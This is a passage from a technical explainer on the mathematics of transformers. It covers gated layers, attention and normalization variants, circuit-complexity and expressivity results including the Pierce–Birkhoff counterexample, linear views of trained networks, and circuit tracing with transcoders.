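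A transformer layer is therefore an exact composition of affine maps and elementwise functions, if different steps can use different elementwise functions. Some such composition had to exist, because by Kolmogorov's theorem sums and one-variable functions can represent every continuous function on a bounded region. The transformer is special because its composition is short and uses only a few familiar functions: the exponential, the reciprocal, the inverse square root, the square and the perceptron's activation function.

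Rewriting products as squares is also an inefficient way to run the model. For 1,000 positions and a head of dimension 64, a full table of scores takes 64 million products, which would become 128 million squares. It usually makes more sense to count products as a basic operation alongside linear maps.

### Gated layers

Many current models, including the Llama family, replace the ordinary perceptron with a gated layer called SwiGLU. It multiplies two linear readings of its input coordinate by coordinate, after applying a nonlinear function to one of them:

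SwiGLU(x) = W₃[(W₁x) ⊙ SiLU(W₂x)].

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching coordinates, and SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is a smooth function that resembles GELU. If the readings at one coordinate are 3 and 2, SiLU turns the 2 into 1.76 and the product is 5.28. If the second reading is −2 instead, the product is −0.72.

SwiGLU as a whole is not elementwise, because each hidden coordinate combines two different readings. But it fits the same description as attention, with linear maps, one elementwise function and one bilinear product. Where the second reading is large and positive, SiLU(t) is nearly t, so the hidden coordinate is close to a product of two linear functions. Where it is large and negative, the coordinate is close to zero. If we used ReLU instead of SiLU, the layer would be quadratic on each of its regions, while an ordinary ReLU perceptron is affine on each. (Without SiLU, the layer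 would be bilinear.)

Because of the extra matrix W₁, designers have to make the layer narrower to keep its size the same. In the billion-parameter model trained in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (Abouzeid, 2026), the stream has 2,048 dimensions and the gated layer has a width of 5,632. The layer's three matrices have 34.6 million weights in total, compared with 33.6 million for an ordinary perceptron four times as wide as the stream.

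### Max-pooling, routing and sampling

Affine maps, products and continuous elementwise functions are all continuous, and so is anything built from them. Building an operation with jumps therefore requires an elementwise function that jumps.

Many image networks use max-pooling, which replaces each small block of numbers with the largest one. Max-pooling is continuous but not elementwise. It still fits the description in terms of linear maps and elementwise functions, because a network of ReLUs can compute it exactly by taking the larger number of each pair until one remains.

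Mixture-of-experts models are harder to break down this way. They replace the perceptron with many alternative perceptrons, called experts. A router, usually a linear map, gives each expert a score, and the layer uses only the k experts with the highest scores. Suppose k is 1, the layer multiplies the chosen expert's output by its softmax weight, and two experts would output 5 and −5 for the current input. If their scores are nearly equal, both weights are close to ½. A tiny change in the input that reverses the order of the scores then moves the layer's output from about 2.5 to about −2.5. Top-k routing is therefore discontinuous wherever it switches between experts with different outputs.

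Routing can also be described with elementwise functions if we include the step function, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 otherwise. An expert is among the top k if fewer than k others have higher scores, and we can count those others by applying the step function to the differences between scores and adding the results. But the slope of a step function is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The usual training procedure therefore gets no information about whether a different choice of experts would have been better, and has to adjust the router through the weights on the chosen experts.

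Choosing the next token also involves jumps. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, one way to sample is to draw a random number between 0 and 1, then pick the first token if the number is below 0.5, the second if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the third otherwise. Changing the draw from 0.79 to 0.81 then changes the token from the second to the third. Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness, but the choice still jumps when the top two probabilities cross. This happens after the last layer, so without top-k routing the probabilities remain a continuous function of the vectors that enter the first layer. The generated text is not continuous in this sense, because each chosen token becomes part of the next input.

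### Attention with elementwise weights

Softmax has to add exponentials over all positions before it can output a single weight. Several designs avoid this sum by applying an elementwise function to each score and dividing by a power of the sequence length n. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes this family, which includes ReLU attention.

The division matters because ReLU weights do not have to add up to 1. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) points out that ReLU attention cannot naturally compute an average. If we repeat the whole input, the output at the last position doubles, although the average stays the same. Dividing by n fixes this. *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023) found that ReLU attention with this division came close to softmax or matched it in image classifiers of several sizes. The paper also tested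 several other elementwise functions and found no clear winner, so it chose ReLU for its speed.

For language models, the best evidence concerns the sigmoid function. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, subtract ln n from each score before applying the sigmoid, which gives weights of

exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + n).

Each weight now depends on only one score. In the worked example, the two weights are 0.67 and 0.50, which add up to 1.18. The table shows average results on a set of language benchmarks.

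| Model | Sequence length | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2,048 | 49.4% | 49.5% |
| 1 billion parameters | 4,096 | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| 1 billion, with extra normalization | 4,096 | 49.4% | 50.2% |
| 7 billion, with extra normalization | 4,096 | 59.0% | 59.6% |

Sigmoid attention matched softmax on short sequences, but training became slightly unstable on longer ones. Ramapuram and colleagues solved this by normalizing the output of attention before adding it to the residual stream. The 7-billion-parameter model with sigmoid attention then trained 1.13 times as fast as the softmax version. *Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) used a similar setup with a billion parameters and also found sigmoid attention comparable to or better than softmax on most benchmarks.

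These models removed one step that is not elementwise and, for long sequences, added another. Other designs also replaced one such step with another. *SimA* (2022) multiplies queries, keys and values without softmax, but first normalizes the queries and keys. Without that normalization, none of several training runs converged. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) describes a form of attention that drops softmax's denominator and applies RMSNorm to the output instead. The exact form of softmax seems unnecessary, but so far these designs have needed something to control the size of attention's output.

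### Elementwise replacements for normalization

There is a simple reason to expect that an elementwise function could imitate normalization. RMSNorm divides xᵢ by a quantity that depends on all the coordinates. If the squares of the other coordinates always added up to the same number C, the result (with gains of 1 and without ε) would be

√d · xᵢ / √(xᵢ² + C),

which depends on xᵢ alone. This function is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at ±√d, so its graph is S-shaped.

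Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs in trained networks and found S-shaped curves. The points for any one token lay on a straight line, because LayerNorm divides all the token's coordinates by the same number. Tokens with extreme values had flatter lines, and all the lines together formed an S. About 99% of the points were in the nearly straight middle part of the S.

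They therefore replaced every normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh,

DyT(x)ᵢ = γᵢ tanh(αxᵢ) + βᵢ,

where training sets the single number α. In Llama models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, the training loss differed from that of RMSNorm by at most 0.01, and average scores on 15 tasks were the same to three decimal places. These models did need some adjustment, including a different starting value for α and an extra scaling factor after the embedding.

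In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for functions that work better than tanh. They found that a good replacement for normalization should be balanced around zero, bounded, responsive to small inputs, and always rising or always falling. Networks that used an unbounded linear function instead of normalization failed to train. The best function they found was Derf, which replaces tanh(αx) with erf(αx + s), where erf is a rescaled version of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. An image classifier reached 82.8% accuracy with Derf, 82.5% with Dynamic Tanh and 82.3% with LayerNorm. In a small GPT-2 language model, Derf only matched LayerNorm.

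Replacements that resemble normalization more closely do not seem to work better for that reason. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a replacement with an inverse square root, like the formula above, and finds that it treats outliers more like LayerNorm than Dynamic Tanh does. In the search by Chen and colleagues, a function of this shape reached 82.3%, below both tanh and erf. Their networks with Derf fit the training data slightly worse than those with normalization, which suggests that Derf's gain came from less overfitting.

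This could be a disadvantage when there is plenty of data. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, trained a GPT-2 model with 64 million parameters on different amounts of text. Dynamic Tanh lowered the validation loss by 27% with 1 million tokens but raised it by 19% with 118 million. Dynamic Tanh also worked poorly with SwiGLU. In a Llama-style model, two of six training runs made no progress, and in further tests the failures disappeared only when Verma replaced SwiGLU with a GELU layer. A plausible reason is that multiplying two readings produces large numbers, for which tanh is nearly flat.

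Abouzeid trained a billion-parameter Llama-style model for 1,000 steps, using two optimizers (the rules that turn errors into weight changes). The table shows the validation loss, where lower is better.

| Method | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 4.20 | 3.54 |
| Derf | 4.19 | 4.29 |

Muon made the weights grow about twice as fast as AdamW did, and near the end of training it had pushed 83% of Derf's outputs in one layer close to their limits. RMSNorm avoids this because it preserves the ratios between coordinates at any scale, while erf turns both 10 and 100 into nearly 1. Starting α at 0.3 instead of 0.5 closed about 80% of the gap under Muon, and dividing part of the input by a running estimate of its size closed 84%. That estimate changes only once per training step, so the function is still elementwise for any given input.

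These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhu and colleagues. The amount of data per parameter doesn't fully explain the difference, because Zhu's largest model was trained on only about three tokens per parameter, and Verma still found a 19% higher loss with almost two. Training length and the choice of α may both matter. Verma and Abouzeid trained for at most a few thousand steps in their main experiments, and a method that learns slowly at first could catch up later. For now, the Llama results show that elementwise replacements can work at 70 billion parameters, and the smaller experiments show they are less reliable than RMSNorm. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) criticizes Dynamic Tanh for not controlling how the stream's variance grows with depth, and proposes a version that limits this growth.

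When several chips share a layer, RMSNorm requires them to exchange information to compute the size of each vector, but an elementwise replacement such as Dynamic Tanh does not. With eight chips, Abouzeid measured this step as 9.4 times faster with Dynamic Tanh. *SCALAR* (2025) uses Dynamic Tanh in small language models because an elementwise function makes it practical to calculate how each output of a perceptron block responds to each input. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) goes further and gradually turns selected normalization layers into fixed linear or affine maps during training, but tests this only on models with up to 30 million parameters.

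Liu and colleagues replaced both softmax and normalization with perceptrons that have at most 32 hidden neurons. For normalization, the perceptron takes the whole vector as input and outputs two numbers, a and b, and the layer computes axᵢ + b for every coordinate. This keeps the product from RMSNorm, but the scaling factor comes from a trained perceptron instead of a fixed formula. In a language model with 70 million parameters, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose only from 30.5 to 31.0 after retraining. But when they froze the original weights of small image classifiers and trained only the new perceptrons, accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points. The perceptrons had not learned to reproduce softmax and LayerNorm, so the rest of the network had to adapt to them.

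## Which functions a transformer can represent

ReLU perceptrons can represent all piecewise linear functions and no others. Which functions a transformer can represent depends on what we assume about attention, numerical precision and input length. The table shows four sets of assumptions and the result under each.

| Attention weights | Input length | Numbers | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU of the scores | fixed | exact | all combinations of sums, products and maxima |
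| softmax, infinitely sharp | fixed | exact | with fixed keys, one constant output per cell of queries |
| softmax | fixed, but the network can grow | exact | close approximations of every continuous function |
| softmax | unlimited, with a fixed network | rounded | at most what constant-depth threshold circuits compute |

### ReLU attention and curved pieces

An attention head with ReLU in place of softmax computes a piecewise cubic polynomial. Lai and colleagues prove this by counting degrees. A score is the product of a query and a key, both of degree 1, so it has degree 2. ReLU either keeps the score or replaces it with 0, and multiplying by a value raises the degree to 3.

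The pieces can have curved sides. Suppose each position holds one number, the query at position 2 is (x₂, 1), the key at position 1 is (x₁, −1), and the value there is x₁. The score is x₁x₂ − 1 (leaving out the constant factor), so position 1 contributes

ReLU(x₁x₂ − 1)·x₁

to the output. This equals x₁²x₂ − x₁ where x₁x₂ > 1 and 0 everywhere else. The boundary x₁x₂ = 1 is a hyperbola, whereas the regions of a ReLU perceptron always have flat sides.

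Degrees multiply when we stack blocks. The perceptron after the attention layer is piecewise linear, so the block keeps the attention layer's degree of 3. The queries, keys and values of the next block are then cubic in the original input, and its output has degree 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. After t blocks the degree is at most 3ᵗ, which is 81 for four blocks and about 1.9 million billion for 32. Residual connections do not change this bound, but normalization does not fit the argument, so Lai and colleagues leave it out.

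### Which piecewise polynomials a transformer can equal

ReLU attention and ReLU perceptrons only add, multiply and take maxima. Lai and colleagues also prove the reverse, that a ReLU transformer can compute any function built from the input coordinates and constants with finitely many of these operations. The main step is multiplication:

ab = a·ReLU(b) − a·ReLU(−b).

One head computes the first product, another computes the second, and the perceptron subtracts the second from the first. For a = 3 and b = −2, the products are 0 and 6, so the result is −6. A ReLU transformer can therefore compute x² exactly, while a ReLU perceptron can only approximate it.

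An attention layer first copies every coordinate to every position, so that numbers from different positions can be multiplied. Two blocks then produce all products of two coordinates, four blocks all products of up to four, and six blocks all products of up to eight. A perceptron can apply any piecewise linear function to these products. The first layer has np² + p heads for p positions with n coordinates each, or 100,100 heads for 100 positions with 10 coordinates each. The heads use different biases at different positions, so each network works for only one sequence length.

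Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, use similar constructions for a practical task. The transformer must predict f(x) for a new input x, given a prompt that lists example inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ = f(xᵢ). ReLU attention layers compute the powers 1, x, x², …, x^d of every input exactly. A final attention layer, which uses the scores themselves as weights, then approximates the polynomial that best fits the examples. The same method works with evenly spaced hat functions instead of powers, in which case two attention layers are enough.

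Whether a ReLU transformer can exactly represent every continuous piecewise polynomial function depends on the Pierce–Birkhoff conjecture, which dates back to a 1956 paper. According to the conjecture, every such function is a maximum of minima of finitely many polynomials. In 2024, Lai and colleagues assumed the conjecture was true and concluded that ReLU transformers can represent all these functions. *Pierce–Birkhoff conjecture is true for splines* (Lai and Lim, 2025) proved the conjecture for functions whose pieces have flat sides. But in September 2026, *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false* (Lai, Lim and Ren, 2026) gave a counterexample with curved pieces. The researchers found it using a group of GPT and Claude models that proposed and checked one another's arguments, after attempts with single models had failed.

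The counterexample has 30 inputs, which are the entries of two symmetric 5 × 5 matrices, X and Y. Let P = XY, and let h be the smallest of the 40 numbers Pᵢᵢ + 4Pᵢⱼ and Pᵢᵢ − 4Pᵢⱼ, where i and j are different. The function f equals h where both h and the determinant of X are positive, and 0 everywhere else. (The determinant is a polynomial of degree 5 that is zero exactly when X has no inverse.)

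This function could jump only where the determinant changes sign while h is positive, which never happens. If h is positive, each diagonal entry of P is, in absolute value, more than four times as large as any other entry in its row, so it is larger than the other four combined. A matrix with this property is invertible, so X is too, and its determinant is not zero.

Lai, Lim and Ren prove that no formula with maxima and minima can represent f. Doubling all the inputs multiplies f by four, and they show that if a function with this property had such a formula, the signs of finitely many polynomials of degree at most 2 would determine its sign. But for any finite list of these polynomials, there are two inputs where the determinant of X has opposite signs, although each polynomial on the list has the same sign at both. Since f is positive where the determinant is positive and 0 where it is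 negative, the formula cannot exist.

The researchers have counterexamples with as few as five inputs and checked several in Lean, including the one with 30. The conjecture is true for one and two inputs and remains open for three and four. ReLU transformers without normalization can therefore exactly represent every continuous piecewise polynomial with flat-sided pieces and some with curved pieces, such as the hyperbola example, but not all. They can still approximate the counterexamples as closely as we like on any bounded region, because they can compute every polynomial.

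### Softmax at zero temperature

Dividing the dot products by a smaller number τ, called the temperature, makes softmax sharper. Standard attention uses the square root of the number of coordinates in a query. In the earlier example this was √2, and dot products of 2 and 1 gave weights of 0.67 and 0.33. The weights become 0.88 and 0.12 at τ = 0.5, and 0.99995 and 0.00005 at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the weight on the key with the largest dot product approaches 1, and the head's output approaches the value at that position.

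If the keys stay fixed, this limit divides the space of possible queries into cells, with one key winning in each. The boundary between two cells is flat, because keys k and l tie where q·(k − l) = 0. In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu (2026) prove that the cells form a power diagram, which assigns each point to the site with the smallest squared distance minus a fixed weight. Here the sites are the keys and the weights are their squared lengths, since

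‖q − k‖² − ‖k‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q·k,

and the right side is smallest when q·k is largest. If all keys are equally long, each query goes to the nearest key. Otherwise longer keys have an advantage, and a short key may never win. For example, with the keys (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (0.3, 0.2), the last has no cell. Even the query (0.3, 0.2) has a dot product of only 0.13 with it, compared with 0.3 with (1, 0).

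The head's output is constant within each cell and usually jumps at the boundaries. With N positions, one head has at most N cells, and H heads together have at most Nᴴ combinations of winners. Su and Liu also count the regions on which a whole network is affine in this limit. Their network has ReLU perceptrons and residual connections but no normalization. Under a technical assumption, the maximum number of regions for L layers grows like N^(L·min(H, d − 1)), where d is the dimension of the stream. With two heads, three layers and d of at least 3, this is N⁶. The result describes how the output depends on one query while the keys stay fixed. In self-attention, changing the input also changes the keys, so the boundaries are generally quadratic, like the hyperbola above.

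At ordinary temperatures, the same key still gets the largest weight, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. But the other keys also get some weight. If the largest dot product exceeds all the others by at least δ, each other weight is at most e^(−δ/τ). Su and Liu conclude that the output differs from the winning value by at most

D(N − 1)e^(−δ/τ),

where D is the largest distance between the winning value and any other. With 1,000 positions and δ/τ = 10, this is about 0.05D. With δ/τ = 5 it is 6.7D, which is no help because the difference can never exceed D anyway. The gap that guarantees a given accuracy therefore grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. Near the boundaries, softmax blends several values. The resulting function is smooth and generally not affine on any region, so the region counts apply only to the limit.

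### Approximating functions on sequences

In 2020, Yun and colleagues proved a universal approximation theorem for softmax transformers too. If the number of positions is fixed and the inputs lie in a bounded region, then for any continuous function from sequences to sequences and any error ε > 0, some transformer differs from the function by less than ε on average over the region. The layers can be narrow, but the number of layers grows as ε shrinks.

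A transformer needs information about positions to represent functions that depend on order. Without it, and without masking, reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs, because each output depends on the vector at its own position and on sums over all positions, which are the same in any order. The word "dog" would therefore get the same final vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

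This rules out even simple functions. Suppose the target copies the first of two numbers to both positions, so (0, 1) becomes (0, 0) and (1, 0) becomes (1, 1). If the transformer sends (0, 1) to (a, b), it must send (1, 0) to (b, a). The number a would then have to be close to both 0 and 1, so the error is at least ½ for one of the two inputs.

Adding a different fixed vector at each position solves the problem. For example, if the inputs lie between 0 and 1, we can add 0 to the first and 2 to the second. The second then lies between 2 and 3, so later layers can distinguish it from the first. Masking also provides some information about order, because each position attends to a different number of earlier ones.

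For ReLU attention, universal approximation follows from Weierstrass's theorem, because ReLU transformers with position-dependent biases can equal every polynomial.

### A fixed transformer on longer and longer inputs

A perceptron has a fixed number of inputs, but the same transformer can process sequences of different lengths. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) therefore does not count the input length n among a transformer's parameters. We can then ask which tasks a single transformer can solve for every n.

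Transformers can be compared with the circuit class TC⁰. A task belongs to TC⁰ if circuits can compute it for every input length n, with depth below a fixed limit and size that grows no faster than some power of n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1, and they can have any number of inputs. The threshold circuits discussed earlier define the same class, because a few layers of majority gates can replace a threshold gate.

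Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC⁰ if it stores numbers with on the order of log n bits. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states the theorem for a single forward pass, meaning one run from input to output. Each layer performs a fixed number of operations, such as adding n short numbers, multiplying or dividing. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can do each of these, so a threshold circuit of fixed depth can also compute the whole transformer.

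A transformer needs more bits of precision to count over longer inputs. A head that gives equal weight to all positions can compute the fraction of inputs that are 1. To decide whether most of 1,001 inputs are 1, the transformer must distinguish 500/1,001 from 501/1,001, which takes about ten bits. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that with a constant number of bits, transformers of constant depth stay within AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. If the input also includes enough blank padding positions, these transformers can compute every function in AC⁰ with constant precision and every function in TC⁰ with growing precision.

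Tracking a ball under five cups is probably outside TC⁰. The input is a list of n swaps, each of which exchanges two cups, and the output is the ball's final position. Barrington's theorem implies that this task is as hard as any in NC¹, a class whose circuits can have a depth that grows with log n. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no fixed transformer with log n bits of precision can solve the task for every n in one pass.

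No one has proved that the two classes differ. A proof would have to rule out circuits of every fixed depth, and even for two hidden layers the known lower bounds are far too weak. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists results that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by October, and its theoretical computer science titles include no such proof.

Some limits on transformers do not depend on unproved conjectures about circuits. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues (2024) with the first unconditional lower bounds for masked transformers with several layers. Their bounds depend on the number of heads times the dimension times the precision, which limits how much information can move between positions. Similar bounds for transformers without masking would be much harder to prove. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that such bounds would imply new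 lower bounds for constant-depth circuits, which would be a breakthrough.

### Writing intermediate steps

A language model adds each token it generates to its input and runs again. If it writes t tokens before answering, which is called chain of thought, it makes t passes in sequence, so the number of consecutive steps can grow with the input.

In the cups problem, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap. Each new position depends only on the last one and the next swap, so each pass is easy, and n swaps take about n tokens. If a fixed transformer wrote only ten tokens for every input, it would still be limited to TC⁰, because ten passes have a fixed total depth.

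*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers can solve exactly the tasks in the class P if the number of written tokens can grow like any fixed power of n. P contains the tasks an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of n. Transformers cannot solve tasks outside P in this setting, because a computer can run the transformer within such a bound. The proof that they can solve every task in P uses a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

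That proof uses attention at zero temperature. It is hard to adapt to softmax because the gaps between the best score and the others shrink as the context grows, while the error bound above requires them to widen. The query and key weights would therefore have to become very large. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) avoids this by letting depth and width grow with the logarithm of the context length. Its construction represents each position as a binary number with one coordinate per bit, which keeps the scores well separated.

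Their softmax transformers simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing a number of tokens proportional to t plus the input length. Most of these tokens record a single step of the machine, including its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Rounding numbers to the 16-bit format bfloat16 is accurate enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. If the model can periodically replace its earlier text with a summary, the context only needs to hold the tape's current contents, and the network's size depends on the tape's length instead of the running time.

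Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by imitating a search procedure. Models with summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size without summaries failed beyond a certain context length. Larger models handled longer contexts, as the theory predicts, but increasing the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. Brösamle and Eckstein caution that a transformer that can represent a procedure may still fail to learn it, and cite evidence that training often fails on tasks like following the cups.

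### Why universal approximation does not contradict the circuit limit

Universal approximation applies to any continuous function, while the circuit limit probably rules out a task as simple as following a ball. These results are compatible because universal approximation lets us choose a large enough network after fixing the input length, whereas the circuit limit applies to a fixed network that must handle inputs of every length.

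A transformer can combine neighboring swaps of the cups in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 rounds for about a million. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that, without writing intermediate steps, softmax transformers with depth proportional to log n can solve every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading an input of length n once. A suitable transformer therefore exists for every length, but if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed depth is enough for all lengths.

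Precision is another difference. Universal approximation allows exact real numbers, while the circuit theorem limits each number to about log n bits.

A language model has a maximum input length, and Kolaitis and Sengupta use 256,000 tokens as an example. Combining that many swaps pairwise takes only 18 rounds. The circuit limit therefore does not prove that a particular model with dozens of layers cannot follow the ball within its context window.

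## Treating a trained network as linear

Linear maps are much easier to analyze than transformers, so researchers often look for some sense in which a trained transformer is linear. They make three different claims:

- For any one input, some matrix turns that input into the network's exact output.
- If we hold certain quantities fixed, such as the attention patterns, other quantities inside the network depend on one another linearly.
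- Some layers are close to linear on typical inputs.

The claim about a single input is true by algebra, so we learn little about a model from it until we know where the matrix comes from. The claim about fixed quantities is also exact, but it doesn't explain those quantities. How close a layer is to linear on typical inputs depends on training and varies widely between models, and even between neighboring layers.

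### A matrix for a single input

Suppose a network sends (1, 2) to 10. The one-row matrices (10, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 4) all do the same, so matching one output doesn't show how the network computed it. To show that, the matrix has to be derived from the network's own steps.

In a ReLU network without biases, the obvious matrix to use for a given input is the one for its activation region, which is also the network's derivative there. In a transformer or a perceptron with GELU, the corresponding matrix, found by holding the input-dependent coefficients fixed, differs from the derivative. For example, SiLU(t) = t·sigmoid(t) is 1.76 at t = 2, where the sigmoid is 0.88. Fixing the sigmoid at 0.88 gives the function 0.88t, which is still 1.76 at t = 2. The slope of SiLU there is 1.09, because raising t also raises the sigmoid, so multiplying the slope by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.76. But the slope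 is better for predicting small changes. When t rises to 2.1, SiLU rises by 0.109, as the slope predicts, while 0.88t rises by only 0.088.

The difference is even larger for normalization. RMSNorm (with gains of 1 and without ε) sends (3, 3) to (1, 1). Freezing the divisor at 3 gives a matrix that multiplies each coordinate by ⅓ and reproduces this output. The derivative at (3, 3) sends the same vector to (0, 0), because making the vector longer or shorter doesn't change its normalized value.

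Golden's 2025 workshop paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applied this kind of freezing to whole language models. Golden's code treats the attention patterns, the divisors in normalization and the nonlinear factors in the activation functions as constants, then takes the derivative of the entire model. This gives one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the vector from which the model predicts the next token.

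The method works for models whose linear layers have no biases. Golden tested it on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the relative error was below 10⁻¹³, which is about the size of rounding error. Using the ordinary derivative instead gave results far from the correct output.

This accuracy confirms that the algebra and code are correct, but it doesn't show that the models are nearly linear. Each frozen step has the form A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input, so the product of these matrices must reproduce the output. The matrix is also not unique. For the product x₁x₂ at (3, 2), freezing x₂ gives the row (2, 0) and freezing x₁ gives (0, 3), and multiplying either row by the input gives 6. In a gated layer, Golden freezes the gate, but freezing the other factor would give a different matrix with the same output.

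Golden found that a few directions account for most of each matrix's effect. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The main output directions of its matrices correspond to candidate next words, including "most" and "first". The main input directions correspond to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", but also to some words with no clear connection to the prompt.

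Golden also computed a matrix at an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into a model's processing of other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The results are preliminary, with one example for each of three models. A matrix dominated by one direction sends almost every vector to a multiple of the same output, so using such a matrix may not differ much from adding a fixed vector for the bridge.

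Another version of the paper calls the property "local linearity", but the workshop version's term, "pointwise", is more accurate because, as Golden notes, the matrices can be extremely different for nearby input embeddings. Each token has a fixed embedding, so edits to text cannot make such small changes, but replacing even one word still requires new matrices. We therefore cannot use the matrices for one prompt to determine what the model would have done if a word had been different.

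### Adding up the paths through attention layers

In a transformer with only attention layers and no normalization, freezing the attention patterns makes everything else linear. Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice, first to record the patterns and then again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones.

Suppose there are two layers with one head each, and let H₁ and H₂ be the linear maps that the heads compute. The first layer turns x into x + H₁x. The second adds H₂ applied to this sum, which gives

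x + H₁x + H₂x + H₂H₁x.

The four terms correspond to four paths through the model: one bypasses both heads, one goes through only the first, one through only the second, and one through both. If H₁ multiplied its input by 2 and H₂ by 3, the result would be x + 2x + 3x + 6x = 12x.

With 12 heads in each layer, there is 1 path that skips every head, 24 paths through a single head and 12·12 = 144 through two heads, for a total of 169. Elhage and colleagues call a pair of heads on the same path a virtual attention head, because it behaves like a single head with its own attention pattern. For example, if both heads attend one position back, the pair attends two positions back.

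The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. Twelve layers of 12 heads have 13¹², or about 23 trillion. Elhage and colleagues measured which paths matter in a two-layer model by keeping the recorded attention patterns and blocking all paths through more than a given number of heads. Paths through two heads barely affected the model's predictions. Most of the improvement in predictions came from paths that went through only one head, in the second layer.

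The layers still interact, because a first-layer head can influence where a second-layer head attends. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". A first-layer head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Sally" records that "Aunt" came before. A second-layer head at the final "Aunt" uses this record to attend to "Sally" and raises its score as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call such second-layer heads induction heads. They also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they don't depend on which words usually go together.

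With frozen attention patterns, the sum over paths shows that the second-layer head copied "Sally", but not why it attended to that token. To explain that, Elhage and colleagues expand the attention score. In the model with 12 heads per layer, information can reach the query and the key by 13 paths each, either directly or through one of the first-layer heads. Since the score is bilinear, it is a sum of 13·13 = 169 terms, one for each pair of paths. The term that matters for induction combines the current token with the output of the first-layer head that marks each position with the previous token.

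### How circuit tracing handles the perceptrons

We can't expand a whole transformer this way because its perceptrons are nonlinear, and a nonlinear function of a sum is generally not the sum of the function's values on each term. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by replacing the perceptrons with transcoders. A transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce a perceptron's output with only a few neurons active at a time. The researchers call these neurons features because each should respond to one recognizable property of the text.

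Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and applies an elementwise function that outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The feature can then contribute to the perceptron outputs in that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 on for each token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with about 235 on for each token, and an error of about 21.7%.

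When the researchers ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its perceptrons, its most likely next token matched the original model's in about half of the test cases. The test cases were ones that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the rate could differ for ordinary text.

To study one prompt, they also freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors at the original model's values and add correction terms for the transcoder's errors. The output then matches the original exactly. Each feature's weighted sum now adds the values of earlier features, token embeddings and correction terms, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The feature's final value is still nonlinear because of the threshold.

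The researchers draw these contributions as a graph and remove the less important parts. For a prompt that begins "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to the output. "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain.

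An exact match on one prompt does not guarantee that the substitute works the same way as the original, so the researchers tested the method in several ways:

- In a representative graph, features and tokens accounted for about 80% of the inputs to the graph's nodes, weighted by importance, and correction terms for the rest. Only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens.
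- The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model.
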